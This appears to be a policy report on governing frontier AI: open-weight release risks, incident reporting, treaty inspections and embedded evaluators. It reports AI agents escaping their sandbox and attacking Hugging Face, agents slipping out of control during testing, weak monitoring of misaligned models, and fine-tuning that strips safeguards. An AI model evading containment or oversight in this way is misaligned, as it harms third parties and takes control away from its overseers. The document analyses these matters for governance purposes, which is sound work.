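Finding a fault doesn't help much once a model's weights are public. When outsiders discover a fault in a hosted model, the provider can withdraw it. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of these may be repeat downloads, but a recall would still depend on a huge number of strangers deleting their copies.

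Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a short period of further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo even techniques designed to resist misuse. So testing the model as released isn't enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test the worst versions others could make from it, for example by fine-tuning it themselves for biological or cyber misuse.

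OpenAI tested how well gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering before it released the model in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The release therefore made nearly all of the closed model's ability in that area publicly available. But other downloadable models, including DeepSeek's R1, performed about as well, so blocking this release would have achieved little. An agreement that binds only some developers has the same weakness, because the others can still release comparable models.

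A more lasting safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less knowledge to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for open-weight models. Inspectors could check the training records to confirm that the material was left out, but only before release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads is misdirected, because many companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Researchers have removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards this way. That is a good reason to test fine-tuning services as well, but fine-tuning a hosted model differs from fine-tuning a downloaded one, because the host can inspect the customer's data and close the account.

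### What a low number of incident reports means

An incident report can expose a danger that no test found, but only if someone notices the incident and chooses, or is required, to report it. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

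California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local explains that the requirement covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The public would not have learned of the attack from mandatory reports alone.

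KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) included incidents at both Google and Meta.

There may be many more incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet. If the figure is right, it came to light through an investigation rather than the reporting system.

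The public may not see even the incidents that companies do report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and provides only for an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 (text on Counsel Stack). OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and in November the state's government proposed wider reporting, but this is not yet law.

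Many other countries impose no duty to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend such reporting and 78 cases where it found none. Public databases don't fill the gap because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

Counting reports can make the less safe company look safer. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, notices 90% of them and reports all of those, which makes 36 reports. Another has 200 incidents, notices 10% and reports half of those, which makes 10. A regulator that punished companies by the number of reports would penalise the first for monitoring its models well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to aviation, where limited immunity encourages people to report safety problems.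 A rise in reports after such a change might reflect better reporting rather than more incidents, as it probably did when New Zealand put cameras on fishing boats.

The capture-recapture method that biologists used on whale meat could help to estimate what is missing. Suppose a company reports 30 incidents in a year, outsiders independently discover 20, and five incidents are on both lists. The company reported a quarter of those the outsiders found, so the total would be about

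30 × 20 ÷ 5 = 120.

Inspectors would have to ignore any report that the company filed only after an outsider contacted it, since counting those reports would make its reporting look better than it was. They would also be assuming that the company is as willing to report incidents that outsiders could not discover as those they could. If it is less willing, the true total is higher than 120.

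## Who should inspect, who may accuse, and what should follow?

An inspector who finds an unlisted data centre or an unreported incident still needs governments to believe the finding and act on it. Whether they do depends partly on who sent the inspector.

### Rivals, international staff and private evaluators

For thirteen years, beginning late in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored every truck leaving it for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) compares 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's staff 47.4% of the time,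 about ten times the rate for two-country treaties.

One reason to use a central inspection body is that it needs fewer inspections when an agreement has many members. If every member inspects every other, two members need two sets of inspections and 20 members need 380 (20 × 19), while a central body needs only 20 sets for 20 members. An accused state also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's finding as a rival's propaganda.

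The researchers see strong precedent for an international inspectorate under a multilateral AI treaty. The precedent looks more modest by their own figures, since more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, and the data record what treaties provided for rather than whether violators were caught. The first serious AI agreement may also be between the United States and China alone, in which case the record suggests that each country would send its own inspectors.

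Rivals have the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly, but they also have a motive to spy, and the host knows it. Rivalry also doesn't guarantee diligence. Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged whaling observers while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Using international staff instead doesn't remove the fear of spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

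An international body would struggle to hire and keep AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced inspectors. AI inspectors would need constant retraining because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months, and many could expect job offers from the companies they inspect.

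Money could solve some of this. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is more than eight times the Ozone Secretariat's budget, but about a tenth of the price of the servers in one 10-megawatt data centre. Governments would have to accept paying inspectors more than they pay their own ministers.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Private evaluators already have the expertise, and in late 2026 two companies gave them internal access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require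 certain redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

Anthropic itself chose METR as an evaluator. The company holds that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it for money, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

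METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their first long assessment and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check the basis for this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

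A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). If a friendly parliament can't see the evidence, a rival government won't either, and China has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's word.

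Evaluators have nevertheless publicly disagreed with the company that gave them access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence. It found the report's own evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

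Unpublished evidence mattered most in a review that METR published between those two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

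OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details come from the organisations' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

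| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight; six staff for four months | Two reports; staff remarks only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing on models used only internally |
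| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious gap under an agreement with a waiting period, because the waiting period covers those models.

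Goodfire's work looks least like inspection. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a treaty body shouldn't count it as an outside check.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers, correctly, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is ahead of the science, since companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra's objection applies much more to checking whether a model is safe than to checking whether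 a chip is on the register.

OpenAI's terms let Transluce publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and let Apollo explain how each restriction limited its conclusions. This would be worth copying into a treaty, because a company loses nothing by refusing access if it can keep the refusal secret.

### Insiders who report a violation

Embedded evaluators are poorly placed to take confidential reports from employees. NPR reports that under Apollo's terms, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with evidence of a forbidden training run would have good reason not to approach them.

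The law offers other channels. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an electrician or accountant who noticed an unlisted building would have to rely on general employment law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors' staff, whom the California law leaves out.

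These laws protect people from their employers. If the government itself is cheating, a whistleblower would have to report to the offender, and telling a foreign inspector could be treason. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Israel hadn't joined the treaty against such weapons, but his sentence would hardly have been lighter if the programme had breached it. Dmitriy Tormosov, who hid the whale passports, waited until the Soviet Union was gone before revealing them.

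An AI agreement could require every member to make it legal to report to the inspectorate. A state willing to cheat on the agreement would probably ignore that clause too, so the inspectorate would need to offer informants protection that doesn't depend on that state, such as encrypted channels and resettlement for their families.

It would also need to doubt its informants. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" described mobile biological weapons laboratories to German intelligence, and the United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. He later admitted inventing it. An insider's report is a good reason to inspect a particular building, but it doesn't justify punishing anyone before inspectors have been there.

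### A suspected data centre, step by step

Suppose an agreement bans unapproved training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a satellite photographs new cooling equipment on a building that its government has listed as a warehouse. The equipment could cool about 10,000 H100s. One possible timetable, with invented dates, is:

| Step | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0 | Analysts compare the photograph with the register and look for heat from the building |
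| Request for explanation | 3 | The inspectorate asks who owns the building and what runs there |
| Inspection | 10 | Inspectors count the chips, test some of their keys and secure the logs |
| Finding | 20 | The inspectorate reports what it found and attaches the government's reply |
| Remedy | 25 | The owner registers the chips and stops any forbidden work |
| Penalty | 60 | Members decide whether to punish the state |

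A site of this size needs 29 days to reach the limit. If the run began on the day of the photograph, the order to stop comes four days before the run ends. If it began a week earlier, the owner finishes 22 days after the photograph and can copy the model before the order comes.

The inspectorate could save time by asking for a temporary shutdown on day 3, together with the request for an explanation. For an innocent owner this would mean seven idle days before the inspection. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that costs

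10,000 × 24 × 7 × $2 = $3.4 million.

An international body could afford to repay the losses from a shutdown if the alarm proved false, which makes shutting down early much easier to justify. An early shutdown would be harder to justify at a hospital or a military site, where no payment makes up for an interruption.

The government might reply that the building houses a cryptocurrency mine, which inspectors could confirm within hours. Or the government might say that the site is military and offer a limited visit, in which inspectors count chips with the screens covered. If it refuses any visit, members shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of a violation, but they could let it automatically trigger the next step, including a halt to new chip deliveries.

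The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some idea of how fast inspectors can get in. A member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can then delay access to the site for up to 108 hours. In those four and a half days, a cheat would struggle to remove 1,250 heavy servers unnoticed, but could easily erase the logs and carry out the model on a few drives. Inspectors might therefore prove that the chips were there without learning what they had been used for.

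A finding should also identify who cheated. If a company hid the chips from its own government, that government can raid the building and prosecute, and other members should help it. If officials ran the site, asking them to investigate is pointless. In the CFC-11 case, China's government acted as the enforcer while disputing how much illegal production there was. An AI inspectorate should expect similar cases that fall between these two situations.

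Registering the chips isn't a sufficient remedy, because the owner would keep whatever the forbidden work had produced. Members could subtract the hidden computing from the state's future allowance, as Indonesia is doing with its excess tuna catch. They could also require the owner to hand over or delete the model, though nobody could be sure that no copy remained.

### Aid, trade and the threat to leave

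After Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline under the ozone treaty, the other parties used conditional aid to bring it into compliance. Similar aid could help a poorer country that can't afford tamper-proof cameras or trained inspectors. It would do little to change the behavior of a government that had cheated to lead the world in AI, since no aid offered would match what that government expected to gain.

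Trade measures have more force when the offender depends on imports. The Montreal Protocol bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a strong reason to join and still gives them a reason to stay. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse to sell chips, memory or chip-making machines to a state that refused inspection. This would hurt a country within a year or two if it buys all its chips, but less if it can make its own. It would also hurt the firms that had been selling to the sanctioned state.

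The ozone parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs, and an AI agreement could similarly suspend a member's vote or its right to buy chips. It shouldn't suspend inspections of that member, since a cheating member would want them to end.

Any of these penalties might make the accused state leave, as other governments feared the Soviet Union would leave the whaling convention. North Korea's case shows the fear can be reasonable. In 1992 nuclear inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration, and early the next year they asked to visit two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It stayed after talks with the United States, and in 1994 it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. After a new accusation that it was secretly enriching uranium, it left in 2003 and tested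 a bomb in 2006.

Another accusation had the opposite result. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defence forbade it. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained publicly for years, while both countries stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and its foreign minister admitted the violation.

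The radar had taken years to build and was useless until finished, so the United States risked little by waiting. The new Soviet leadership also wanted further arms agreements. A state close to finishing a decisive AI model would have no reason to wait and little to gain from staying in the agreement.

Members could delay and penalize withdrawal by requiring a year's notice, keeping inspectors at the declared sites during that year, and stopping chip sales on the day a state gives notice. A determined government could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would clearly warn the other members and perhaps give them some time to respond.

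### Automatic triggers or diplomatic judgement

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a challenge inspection, and none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use such rights when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual computing should trigger an inspection automatically, without any government making an accusation. A monitoring network would gather data from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and voluntary reports. Inspectors would also routinely visit the largest sites.

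Nobody wanted to accuse the Soviet Union over its whaling. A rule that automatically sent inspectors to any fleet far larger than its quota required would have made an accusation unnecessary. Under an AI agreement, a government would also lose less face if a formula selected its data centre for inspection than if a rival did, and officials couldn't delay the visit to protect an unrelated trade negotiation.

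However, much of the proposal's data would come from the suspected state's own grid operators and companies, so it would not be an independent signal. Publishing the trigger would also help cheaters avoid it. If inspectors investigate every unexplained load above 5 megawatts, a cheater will build several 4-megawatt sites. Inspectors would therefore need to make some visits at random and others based on intelligence, in addition to those the trigger prompts.

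Diplomats have good reasons to want discretion over the later steps. They may know that an alarm came from a faulty meter, or that a government is about to arrest the people responsible. They may hold evidence that they can't publish without exposing a spy. Many alarms are likely to be false, so automatic penalties would also fall on innocent states. A penalty that took effect during a military crisis could make the crisis worse.

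The case is stronger for making every step through the inspection automatic and having members vote on penalties. A mistaken inspection wastes some money and causes some embarrassment, while a mistaken trade ban could break the agreement. The finding should become public on a fixed date, even if members have not agreed on a response, so that they can't quietly shelve it.

Where members vote on an inspection, the result can depend on whether the rule requires votes to stop it or votes to approve it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it, so opponents need 31 votes. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection, so 22 members could block one by abstaining.
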